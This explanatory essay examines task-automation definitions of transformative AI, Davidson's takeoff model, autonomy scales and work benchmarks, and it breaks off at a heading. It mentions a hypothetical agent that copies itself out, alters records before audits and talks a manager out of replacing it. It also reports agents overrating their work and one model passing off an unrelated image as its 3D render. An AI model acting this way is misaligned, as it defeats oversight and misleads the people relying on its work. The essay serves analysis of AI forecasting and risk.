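# Task-automation definitions of transformative AI and what they leave out

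## What is a task-automation definition of transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A task-automation definition sets a milestone for this by specifying how much human work AI must be able to do, such as every job that people now do remotely, most economically valuable work, or all cognitive tasks. Forecasters predict when AI will reach such milestones, and OpenAI uses one to describe its mission. The milestones also appear in debates about catastrophe from AI, though the arguments there often depend instead on whether AI systems work without people, pursue lasting goals and understand power.

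The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. It defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as either revolution. Karnofsky wanted a looser term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can). AI that lacks many human abilities might still transform the world through a few domains, for instance by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments.

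*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) also applies the term "transformative" to smaller changes. It distinguishes three levels, all of which involve change that no motivated group could in practice reverse. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, without a qualifier, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, and only this level matches Karnofsky's comparison. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find that clusters of technologies have had effects of that size, but they find no clear evidence that any single technology has.

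Definitions by effect are awkward to use in forecasting. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity. AI that did so would certainly be transformative, but a transformation of this kind is what has to be forecast. It is, in the words of a footnote, "the result, not the cause". Forecasting when the transition will come requires identifying something earlier that causes it.

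Karnofsky conceded that the historical comparison left much room for judgment, and added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. Two still depend on AI's effects: AI that could do all the work of the scientists behind some revolutionary technology, and AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives a revolution. The third depends on how much human work AI can do. It covers AI that can perform the tasks behind the majority of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people. Karnofsky thought such AI would quite likely cause a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, but added that neither definition strictly implies the other.

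### Why forecasters count tasks

Tasks appeal to forecasters partly because lists of them already exist. Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks, according to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends. Their standard tool is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers nearly 1,000 occupations.

Forecasters who count tasks also don't need a theory of intelligence. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of a 2023 Google DeepMind proposal for a scale of AGI levels, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the scale grades what an AI can do, not how it does it. But counting tasks is easier than measuring intelligence only after someone has decided which tasks to count, and the proposal did not specify which tasks to use or how many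 make a system general.

There is also an economic reason to expect the number of tasks AI can do to track how transformative it is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radical change would probably come from AI that can do most economically relevant tasks, whether as one human-level intelligence or as many separate services. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates large effects even from automating remote work alone. If AI multiplied the supply of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, US output would about double under a pessimistic assumption about how well remote work can substitute for in-person work, and grow more than tenfold under the assumption Epoch considers more likely.

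Those results depend on what digital workers can do and how many there are. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can perform (the extensive margin) from the number of "digital worker" equivalents available to perform them (the intensive margin). A task-automation definition fixes the share, but it constrains the number only indirectly, when it includes a condition on cost.

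### The main definitions and their parts

The best-known wording is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles*, a newer statement by the company's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports when 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences expected "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a fuller wording, which tells respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being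 accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys, also defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents place the two milestones decades apart, even though the definitions seem almost equivalent.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, made for Open Philanthropy, uses two milestones: AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI that could readily do 100% of them. The model measures the speed of takeoff by the time between them.

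Other forecasters leave out physical work by restricting the list to remote jobs. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses "full automation of remote work" as its milestone. Epoch AI defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines AGI as AI that can take over the vast majority of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. The briefing also lists definitions based on money instead of work, such as the $100 billion in profits that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on.

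| Definition | Which work | How weighted | Threshold | Standard | Capability or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, task test | Tasks behind full-time jobs in 2016 | By number of jobs or by wages | More than half | Unaided, at about the cost of a person | Capability |
| OpenAI, Charter | Economically valuable work | By economic value, method unstated | Most | Better than humans, "highly autonomous" | Not stated |
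| High-level machine intelligence, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Every task, ignoring advantages of being human | No weights needed | All | Better and cheaper than workers, unaided | Capability |
| Full automation of labor, AI Impacts | Every occupation | No weights needed | All | Better and cheaper than workers | Capability |
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks | By economic value in 2020 | 20%, then 100% | AI could readily do the task | Capability |
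| Remote work, Erdil | Work that people can do from home | By wages | All | Not stated | Mixed: a capability milestone with a revenue yardstick |
| METR | Non-physical work | Not stated | Vast majority | Expert level, including months-long projects | Not stated |

Small differences in these parts can greatly change what counts as reaching a milestone, most obviously when they concern physical work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Sometimes the definition changes but the term stays the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives "high-level machine intelligence" its original "every task" wording, "seemingly including robotics". *Forecast how AI will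 progress in 2026*, from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, uses the same term for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Both appear to describe the same group of forecasters, with the same median year of 2030, so it is hard to know whether those forecasters were including physical work such as plumbing.

Some definitions also fix the list of work at a certain date. Karnofsky's covers the jobs of 2016, and in *AI Timelines*, a written debate between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, the milestone is the year when 99% of "currently fully remote jobs" become automatable. A fixed date makes sense because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones, so AI might never automate everything on a list that was kept up to date. But AI could automate everything on a fixed list while people still had plenty of work that was not on it.

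Whether a definition counts tasks, occupations or wages matters about as much as which tasks it lists. For its study of remote work, Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O\*NET and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. But only 13% of occupations had five top tasks that could all be done remotely. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman classified 37% of US jobs, which pay 46% of US wages, as work that people can do entirely from home. Some of the gap between the studies may reflect looser standards during the pandemic, when a doctor's video call counted as an appointment. Even so, "all remote work" could mean anything from 13% of occupations to 46% of wages. Erdil uses the wage figure to estimate that remote work pays roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and treats that amount as the revenue AI would have to earn.

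An AI that can do the individual tasks in a job cannot necessarily do the whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of AI on realistic digital work. They concluded that high scores would not imply that AI could automate digital professions end to end, because the test tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Thresholds are often vaguer than they look. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader of its blog objected that this definition is useless until somebody puts a number on "virtually", since 99% may be much harder to reach than 98%. "Useless" seems too strong, because a loose threshold still rules out a great deal. But the vagueness matters when forecasters compare dates, because two people with the same view of AI could give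 dates years apart if only one of them counts the last few percent of tasks.

The standard of performance is also underspecified. "Outperform humans" leaves open which humans, and a system that matches an average worker may be far from matching a specialist. Definitions with a cost condition are stricter, because an AI that did a lawyer's work at ten times a lawyer's fee would not meet them. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts by well-known researchers using a common standard of better quality, speed and cost than humans, which it describes as "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

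The evidence needed to show that AI meets a definition depends on whether the definition concerns capability or deployment. Under the surveys' "feasibility, not adoption" criterion, AI could reach the milestone even if offices had changed little. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) defined transformative AI as AI that "significantly transforms society by replacing humans" for at least 50% of economically useful work. This definition requires AI to actually replace people. It also requires society to be transformed, which brings back the difficulty that made a definition based on tasks attractive.

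### Three properties outside the count

A task share measures what gets done, and most of the definitions don't specify how. The terms "unaided" and "highly autonomous" come closest to describing the system itself.

*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system works, makes decisions and keeps running without people. A system might complete an afternoon's errand alone but not a year-long project.

*Coherent goals* are objectives that are stable enough across tasks and over time that someone could use them to predict what a system will do. A system that adopts the aim of its latest instruction and drops it afterward has goals, but they aren't coherent.

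Carlsmith uses *strategic awareness* to mean planning with a reasonably accurate model of the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

A good shop manager can run the place alone for a month while the owner is abroad. The manager's choices about stock, staff and prices all serve one aim, such as building up a base of regular customers, and the manager knows that whoever holds the keys, the bank login and the suppliers' trust is hard to dismiss. Separate programs for ordering stock, planning shifts and setting prices could do much of the same work without a common aim or any model of who controls the shop, while a person checked the results.

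Carlsmith's argument about catastrophe concerns *APS systems*, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give real power when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. This is a weaker condition than having coherent goals, because the objectives need not be long-term or constant across circumstances. To make the capability condition more precise, Carlsmith prefers a standard close to the survey wording, unaided machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He does not think the danger requires that much capability. Even this demanding standard covers only the capability condition, not agentic planning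 or strategic awareness.

Does AI have to be autonomous, hold coherent goals and be strategically aware to meet a task-automation definition? If so, a forecast of when AI will meet the definition is also a forecast of when the danger that concerns Carlsmith becomes possible. If not, AI could meet the definition without posing that danger, or the danger could arrive years earlier.

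## How is a share of automated tasks worked out, and what does it leave unrecorded?

Saying that AI does 20% or 60% of human work requires deciding which tasks to include, how much each one counts and when to credit AI with doing it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made these decisions in unusual detail to estimate the length of takeoff, the time between his milestones of 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks.

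### The list and the weights

The *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of Davidson's full text, defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers far more than office work. When a plumber examines a leak, chooses a way to fix it and decides from second to second what to do next, all of that counts as cognitive, and only the purely physical labor does not. The definition therefore covers more tasks than Erdil's "full automation of remote work", which leaves out plumbers altogether.

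Davidson's examples of tasks include proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof, giving medical advice and devising a strategy to meet a specified objective. Each of these has subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own, and his percentages refer to the smallest subtasks. At that level he can treat every task as something AI either can or can't do.

Each task is weighted by its share of total pay. To find that share, one multiplies the time each person spends on the task by that person's hourly wage, adds up the results for everyone, and divides by everything that people earn. Davidson uses pay from 2020. A nurse who makes $40 an hour and spends ten hours a week on patient records adds $400 a week to the total for record-keeping. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, has a weight of zero however much thought it takes.

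These rules amount to a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Here S is the task share and wᵢ is the weight of task i. The weights add up to 1. The term aᵢ is 1 if AI can do task i and 0 if it can't.

### When AI gets credit for a task

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when aᵢ is 1. Davidson says that AI can "readily" perform a task if it would be profitable for organizations to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and they could finish within a year if they made this a priority. By this definition, a model that writes excellent discharge letters can't readily perform that task if a hospital would have to spend three years rebuilding its records system before the model could access the facts.

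A rule of this kind can change the result severalfold. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks from the O\*NET database. The models judged whether a present-day AI system could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system could do this by itself, 0 if AI couldn't do it at all, and by convention a half if AI would need extra software, deeper integration with an employer's systems or the ability to interpret images. An occupation's score is a weighted sum like the one above, with shares of working time as the weights.

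Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit for the tasks in between and counted the US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. In one version of their index, the same ratings of the same AI gave a count of 8.6 million with no credit and 45.0 million with full credit. They conclude that no data can settle how much credit is right. These counts are not estimates of Davidson's share, because halving the time a worker needs for a task is a weaker condition than taking over the task. But his one-year limit divides much the same group of tasks into those that count and those that don't, and a five-year limit would give a higher share for the same AI.

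The result also depends on who rates the tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Yin and colleagues gave three recent AI models the same instructions for rating tasks. The models' average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisory roles and for jobs that combine cognitive and physical work. Davidson didn't claim that his share of automated tasks was easy to measure, and he conceded in the *Takeoff speeds report* that such metrics risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

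### Performing a task and automating it

In Davidson's sense, AI automates a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace all the people who do it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI systems must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. Suppose a system could readily perform half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough computing power to run one copy. It could fill in for one worker at a time, and nearly everyone else would carry on as before.

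Davidson's definition of AGI requires only that AI can perform roughly all cognitive tasks, so a single copy is enough. His 20% and 100% milestones also require enough copies to do the work. In his model, this difference changes the length of takeoff by less than a year, because computing power for running copies rarely limits automation. He also set aside the cost of each copy when judging what AI can perform. He estimated that renting as much computing power as a human brain uses would cost about $10 an hour, and he expected the price to fall.

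Both measures concern what AI could do if organizations chose to use it. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI's abilities will take about three years to go from 20% to 100%. He expects actual use to take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, if AI does what people intend. He expects this delay because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organizations will resist being replaced, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions.

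### From a share to a forecast

The share converts easily into money. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that went to workers. AI that could do 20% of the work would therefore be worth

$100 trillion × ½ × 20% = $10 trillion a year.

Each percentage point comes to about $0.5 trillion. When Davidson was writing, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He thought $10 trillion was somewhat too high in that many tasks include some physical labor, but too low in that AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced.

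He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

Economists find a share convenient because it fits directly into a growth model. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and produces at least as much at each of them as people did. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, so twice as many people work on each remaining task, and total output doubles. If AI then produces far more at its tasks than people did, output rises further, until the tasks that still need people limit it. On Davidson's best guess about how strongly they limit it, this could raise output by at most another factor of four.

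A footnote in the copy of the report on Open Philanthropy's site gives the general rule. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output grows by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. The full model lowers these figures by adding machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. The lower bound uses no fact about AI except x, and the upper bound adds only the assumption that AI is plentiful. Davidson could therefore estimate economic effects without deciding what sort of system would do the work.

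To forecast the length of takeoff, Davidson divided a distance by a speed. He measured the distance in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation that goes into training an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence for this estimate was thin. Training the language model GPT-3 had taken about 300 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2, and he guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much effective compute. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggested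 about 100 times as much.

He estimated that human investment alone would increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year and so cross the gap in eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI also speeds up AI research, cut this to about five. He then ran the simulation repeatedly with inputs drawn from the ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years; a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies an online version, gives a median of 3.6 years.

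These numbers date from 2023, and forecasters have since built newer models. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has added a note to the report saying that some of its content may be outdated. Davidson's definitions of a task share are still useful, even if his dates are outdated.

### Why the year of the list matters

A share means little without the year used to weight the tasks. In 1700 most people worked in agriculture, and Davidson suggests in his shorter post that machines may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then. Today's machines might therefore score above 0.8 with weights from 1700, but the same farm machines would score close to zero with weights from 2020, because hardly anyone still earned a living from the work they had taken over.

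Weights from 2020 also leave out every task that people have taken up since, including those that AI creates. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his measure. Even the standard task list changes. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates to O\*NET since 2023, which have added, dropped or re-rated tasks.

Davidson instead took farming to show that simple methods may automate a large share of the work without bringing full automation close. AI might likewise reach 20% by methods that stop well short of 100%. The history of farming also shows that a large share of work can be automated without an agent. Tractors and combine harvesters have no objectives, and they helped automate farm work over generations in which people drove them, repaired them and found other jobs.

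### What the model cannot date

Davidson says his model can forecast when AI could readily add $10 trillion a year to world output or automate 30% of research and development. It can also forecast when the world economy will be growing by 30% a year, or when AI will produce more cognitive output than 10 billion people.

Davidson's model can't predict when AI will have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The model also can't predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception, or when AI would kill everyone if its aims did not match ours. Davidson thinks these are plausibly correlated with things the model can predict.

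In the model, more effective compute enables AI to do more tasks. If it also makes AI better at deceiving people, AI's skill at deception will tend to rise with the share of tasks it can do. But the model doesn't estimate how much compute skilled deception takes. AI might become skilled at deception when it can do 10% of tasks or 90%, and either would be consistent with the same forecast of automation.

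The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests a way around this. A forecaster could translate a milestone such as "misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power" into the model's terms, for instance by estimating how much compute it would take to train such an AI, and then use the model to get a date. The date would be only as good as that estimate, which would have to come from evidence about how AI systems behave because the list of tasks doesn't provide it. Davidson also believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, but he added that judgment to the model and didn't derive it from the simulations.

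### Two kinds of AI with the same score

In a small hypothetical economy, employers pay $10 million a year for six cognitive tasks, and AI can readily do four of them.

| Task | Pay in 2020 | Weight (wᵢ) | Can AI do it? (aᵢ) | Adds to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | $2.0 million | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Assessing insurance claims | $1.5 million | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Writing software | $1.5 million | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
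| Drafting contracts | $1.0 million | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Negotiating with large clients | $2.5 million | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Managing staff | $1.5 million | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **$10.0 million** | **1.00** | | **0.60** |

Suppose first that the AI consists of four separate services, such as one that answers customers and another that assesses claims. Each starts up when a clerk sends it a case, returns its answer and keeps no memory of the case.

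Now suppose the company had instead bought a single agent that runs all year. It keeps notes from one month to the next, holds the passwords to the company's accounts and decides for itself what to work on, always with the aim of raising profits. It matches the services on the same four tasks and fails at the same two. Every entry in the table stays the same and S is again 0.60, so someone who knew only the score couldn't tell which of the two the company had bought.

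This happens partly because each aᵢ in the sum concerns a single task. No term in the formula depends on whether the system that assessed a claim also wrote the customer's contract, or remembered one while doing the other. Lund and colleagues similarly criticize exposure scores in general for missing the "connective tissue" between the items on a list. They point to a model by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over runs of neighboring steps in a process, so the order of the steps affects which jobs are at risk. Davidson acknowledges that his model ignores a related possibility, that AI's ability to do one task may depend on whether it has already taken over nearby ones.

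The weights also leave out any task that no employer in this economy paid anyone to do in 2020. If the agent learned to copy itself to an outside computer, alter its own records before an audit and talk a manager out of replacing it, S would stay at 0.60, because those tasks have a weight of zero.

Some dangerous skills do have a market. Companies hire people to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses, for example. But if that work earned a thousandth of all wages, an AI that mastered it would add only 0.001 to the share. The share would be no higher if the AI were better than every human hacker, because aᵢ can't go above 1, even though Carlsmith's argument about catastrophe depends on AI outperforming the best humans at such skills.

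In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects developers to train AI specifically for economically valuable tasks and not for taking over the world, with military uses as a possible exception. If so, skills that nobody pays for may lag behind the skills those tasks require. This is a reasonable expectation about training, but skills carry over from one task to another. An agent that has learned to write software and calm angry customers has also learned something about breaking into systems and persuading people, whether or not anyone intended it.

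Finally, the score records only results, not what kind of system produced them. A good contract counts the same whether it came from a program that starts afresh with each request or from an agent with plans for the coming year. Davidson openly accepts this. He says AGI could be one general system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks his model fits the second description better. He still expects a single system that exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks to follow soon afterward.

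*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for many systems working together. Agents with different skills pass work to one another through shared communication protocols, and together they can produce work, such as a financial analysis, that may be beyond any one of them. If the four services in the example were connected this way, some of the clerks' work would disappear. The company would have something between a set of tools and an agent, but its score on the same four tasks would still be 0.60.

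A footnote in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* considers AI that makes the world's cognitive output ten times as large as it would be without AI. Davidson writes that such systems may be much less risky if they make no plans and have no awareness of people and the levers of power than if they do.

The example shows only that a score of 60% is compatible with both kinds of AI. It doesn't show that they are equally likely, or that both could reach 100%, because it simply stipulates that the services and the agent can do the same tasks. Real services with no memory might never manage to negotiate with a client over six weeks, whereas an agent that remembered every meeting might. Their scores would then differ, and a high enough share of automated tasks would be evidence of persistence.

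How much we can learn from a high share depends on how finely the list divides the work. A negotiation can be split into small tasks such as reading a message, estimating the lowest price the other side will take and drafting an offer, and a separate service could do each one. Someone still has to judge whether a concession today is worth making for the sake of next month's deal. That judgment is a cognitive task under Davidson's definition, because someone does it with their brain and earns money while doing it. AI that could do 100% of the list would therefore have to make such judgments too, but AI that could do 60% might make none of them, because they could all be in the 40% that people still do.

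The clerks in the example also choose which cases to send to the services and notice when an answer looks wrong. This work isn't on the list of tasks. Nobody was paid to do it in 2020, because the services did not exist, so it has no weight. The share of tasks that AI can perform would still be 60% whether the company employed two such clerks or two hundred.

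## Does automating most work mean working without people?

The clerks who choose cases and catch bad answers show that AI can do a task by itself without doing a whole job by itself. "Autonomy" can mean at least four things here, and the four services in the example had only the first, the ability to finish a task unaided. The second is the ability to work for long without supervision, which would have required each service to notice its own mistakes and decide what to do next for weeks at a time. The third is authority to act, such as permission to pay a claim from the company's account without asking. The fourth is the ability to keep going if people were gone. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate when AI systems might be able to sustain themselves and grow in number even if every human died.

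Each kind of autonomy can exist without the others. A bank's standing order moves money every month for years without anyone approving the payments, but it can't do tasks that require judgment. A model that drafts excellent contracts may not be allowed to send them. An agent might run a company's accounts for a year with full authority and still stop within hours if people stopped running the power station.

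### Which kinds the definitions require

All the main task-automation definitions require or assume that AI can finish tasks unaided. They differ mostly in whether AI must also work unsupervised for long periods, and few of them mention long unsupervised work directly.

| Definition | Finishing tasks unaided | Working long without supervision | Authority to act | Keeping going without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
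| Karnofsky, task test | Yes | Only if the tasks it counts are long | No | No |
| OpenAI, Charter | Yes | Probably, as part of "highly autonomous" | Unclear | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Yes, because "every task" includes long ones | No | No, but it requires the skills |
| Full automation of labor, AI Impacts | Yes | Yes, because it covers whole occupations | No | No, but it requires the skills |
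| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | Yes, for small subtasks | No | No | No |
| Davidson, 100% of cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes, because supervising is a cognitive task | No | No |
| Remote work, Erdil | Yes | Yes, because it covers whole jobs | Some, if AI must also earn the revenue | No |
| METR, briefing on AGI | Yes | Yes, for months | No | No |

Nearly all of these definitions leave out authority because they concern what AI could do, not what people let it do. If AI prescribed drugs better and more cheaply than any doctor, it would count toward the surveys' milestone even in a country that banned it from prescribing.

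OpenAI's wording is the hardest to classify. "Highly autonomous" could mean working unaided, working unsupervised for long periods, having authority, or all three. Around the start of 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition of AGI. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra was among those who disagreed, writing in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The definition can't settle such a dispute, because two people could agree on everything the model can do and still disagree about whether it is highly autonomous.

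The two survey definitions come closest to requiring AI that could keep running without people. "Every task" includes mining copper and repairing power lines, so AI that met the definition would have the skills to maintain its own supply of chips and electricity. But AI could meet the definition as long as people could build the necessary machines, even if nobody had built them.

### Why "Levels of AGI" uses a separate scale for autonomy

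*Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates capability by performance and generality. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (at least the 90th percentile), "exceptional" (at least the 99th) and "superhuman". Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance level, and general systems must also handle tasks such as learning new skills.

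Autonomy has its own six-level scale. At the lowest level, people do everything without AI. At the next four, AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert, and at the highest it is a fully autonomous agent. A consultant does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. An expert leads the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.

The paper uses two scales because people choose how to use a system after they have built it. In the paper's terms, more capable AI "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining which level people will pick. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may still drive to teach a learner, for fun, or to cope with weather that blinds the sensors. Developers might likewise build an AGI and decide not to run it autonomously. For the same reason, Morris and colleagues define AGI by capability, not deployment.

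Separating the scales also helps people judge risk. The paper associates AI as a consultant with risks such as over-trust, and AI as an agent with misalignment and concentration of power. The same model could pose either set of risks, depending on how people used it. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's labor-replacement threshold to "exceptional AGI", the level at which they expect full autonomy to become workable. On this view, reaching OpenAI's milestone would make fully autonomous AI practical but wouldn't mean anyone was using it.

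The autonomy scale combines supervision with authority, even though a system that "leads the work" may or may not have permission to spend money. It also assumes that a fully autonomous AI acts as people intend and consults them when it should. It is unclear where the scale would place an agent with the same permissions but worse behavior.

People may give a system less control than it could handle, as with the self-driving car, but they can also hand over control long before a system is exceptional. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025) rank systems by how much control the model has over a program's steps. At the lowest level, the model only produces text for a program that people wrote. Higher up, it chooses which branch of the program to follow, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. At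 the highest level, it writes and runs new code. A mediocre model can reach that level if a developer adds a few lines of software that run whatever it writes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows with the control they give up, and they oppose building any system at the highest level.

### What tests of automated work record

Three well-known tests measure how well AI does realistic paid work or how long a task it can complete. In all three, people prepare the work before the AI starts.

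GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US output. According to Epoch AI, it has 1,320 tasks, each calling for work a professional might hand in, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field compares the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. On a set of 220 tasks, experts judged its work at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In updated results, the top model scored roughly 74%.

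The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has a newer ranking that uses GDPval tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 is first with an Elo rating of 1,866. The ranking fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so by the standard Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with it. But the ranking compares models with one another, not with people, so it can't show how close any of them is to doing the work at a professional's standard.

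GDPval is a good test of whether AI can finish a task unaided, but a much weaker test of how much supervision it needs. In an office, somebody has to realize that a client needs a report, find the right files, explain what the report is for and check it before it goes out. In GDPval, people choose the task, supply the files and explain the purpose in advance, and graders check the result. A model could match experts on every task and still depend on a manager to do this other work.

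Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on larger pieces of work, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raised the mean to 28.9 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

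When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completes 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. In July 2026, Clark (2026) gave the new record as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. By either figure, the rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months, and the best agent still failed more than four in five projects.

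The projects come closer than GDPval's tasks to work without supervision, since an agent can spend up to 24 hours on one. But the designers left out any work that requires direct contact with the client. Freelancers often ask what a client meant, show a draft and make changes. An agent could complete all 240 projects without showing that it can do these things.

The center also found that agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely check it critically. It therefore added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. This improved the results, so AI can already do some of the supervision itself.

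AI did much worse when the center tried using it in place of the human judges. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%, and it accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people accepted 8.33%. In one project, a client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of the room, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from it. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and using such programs is one of the things current agents do worst. The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but a business that relied on it to decide what to send to clients would have sent out a lot of bad work.

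### What a time horizon measures

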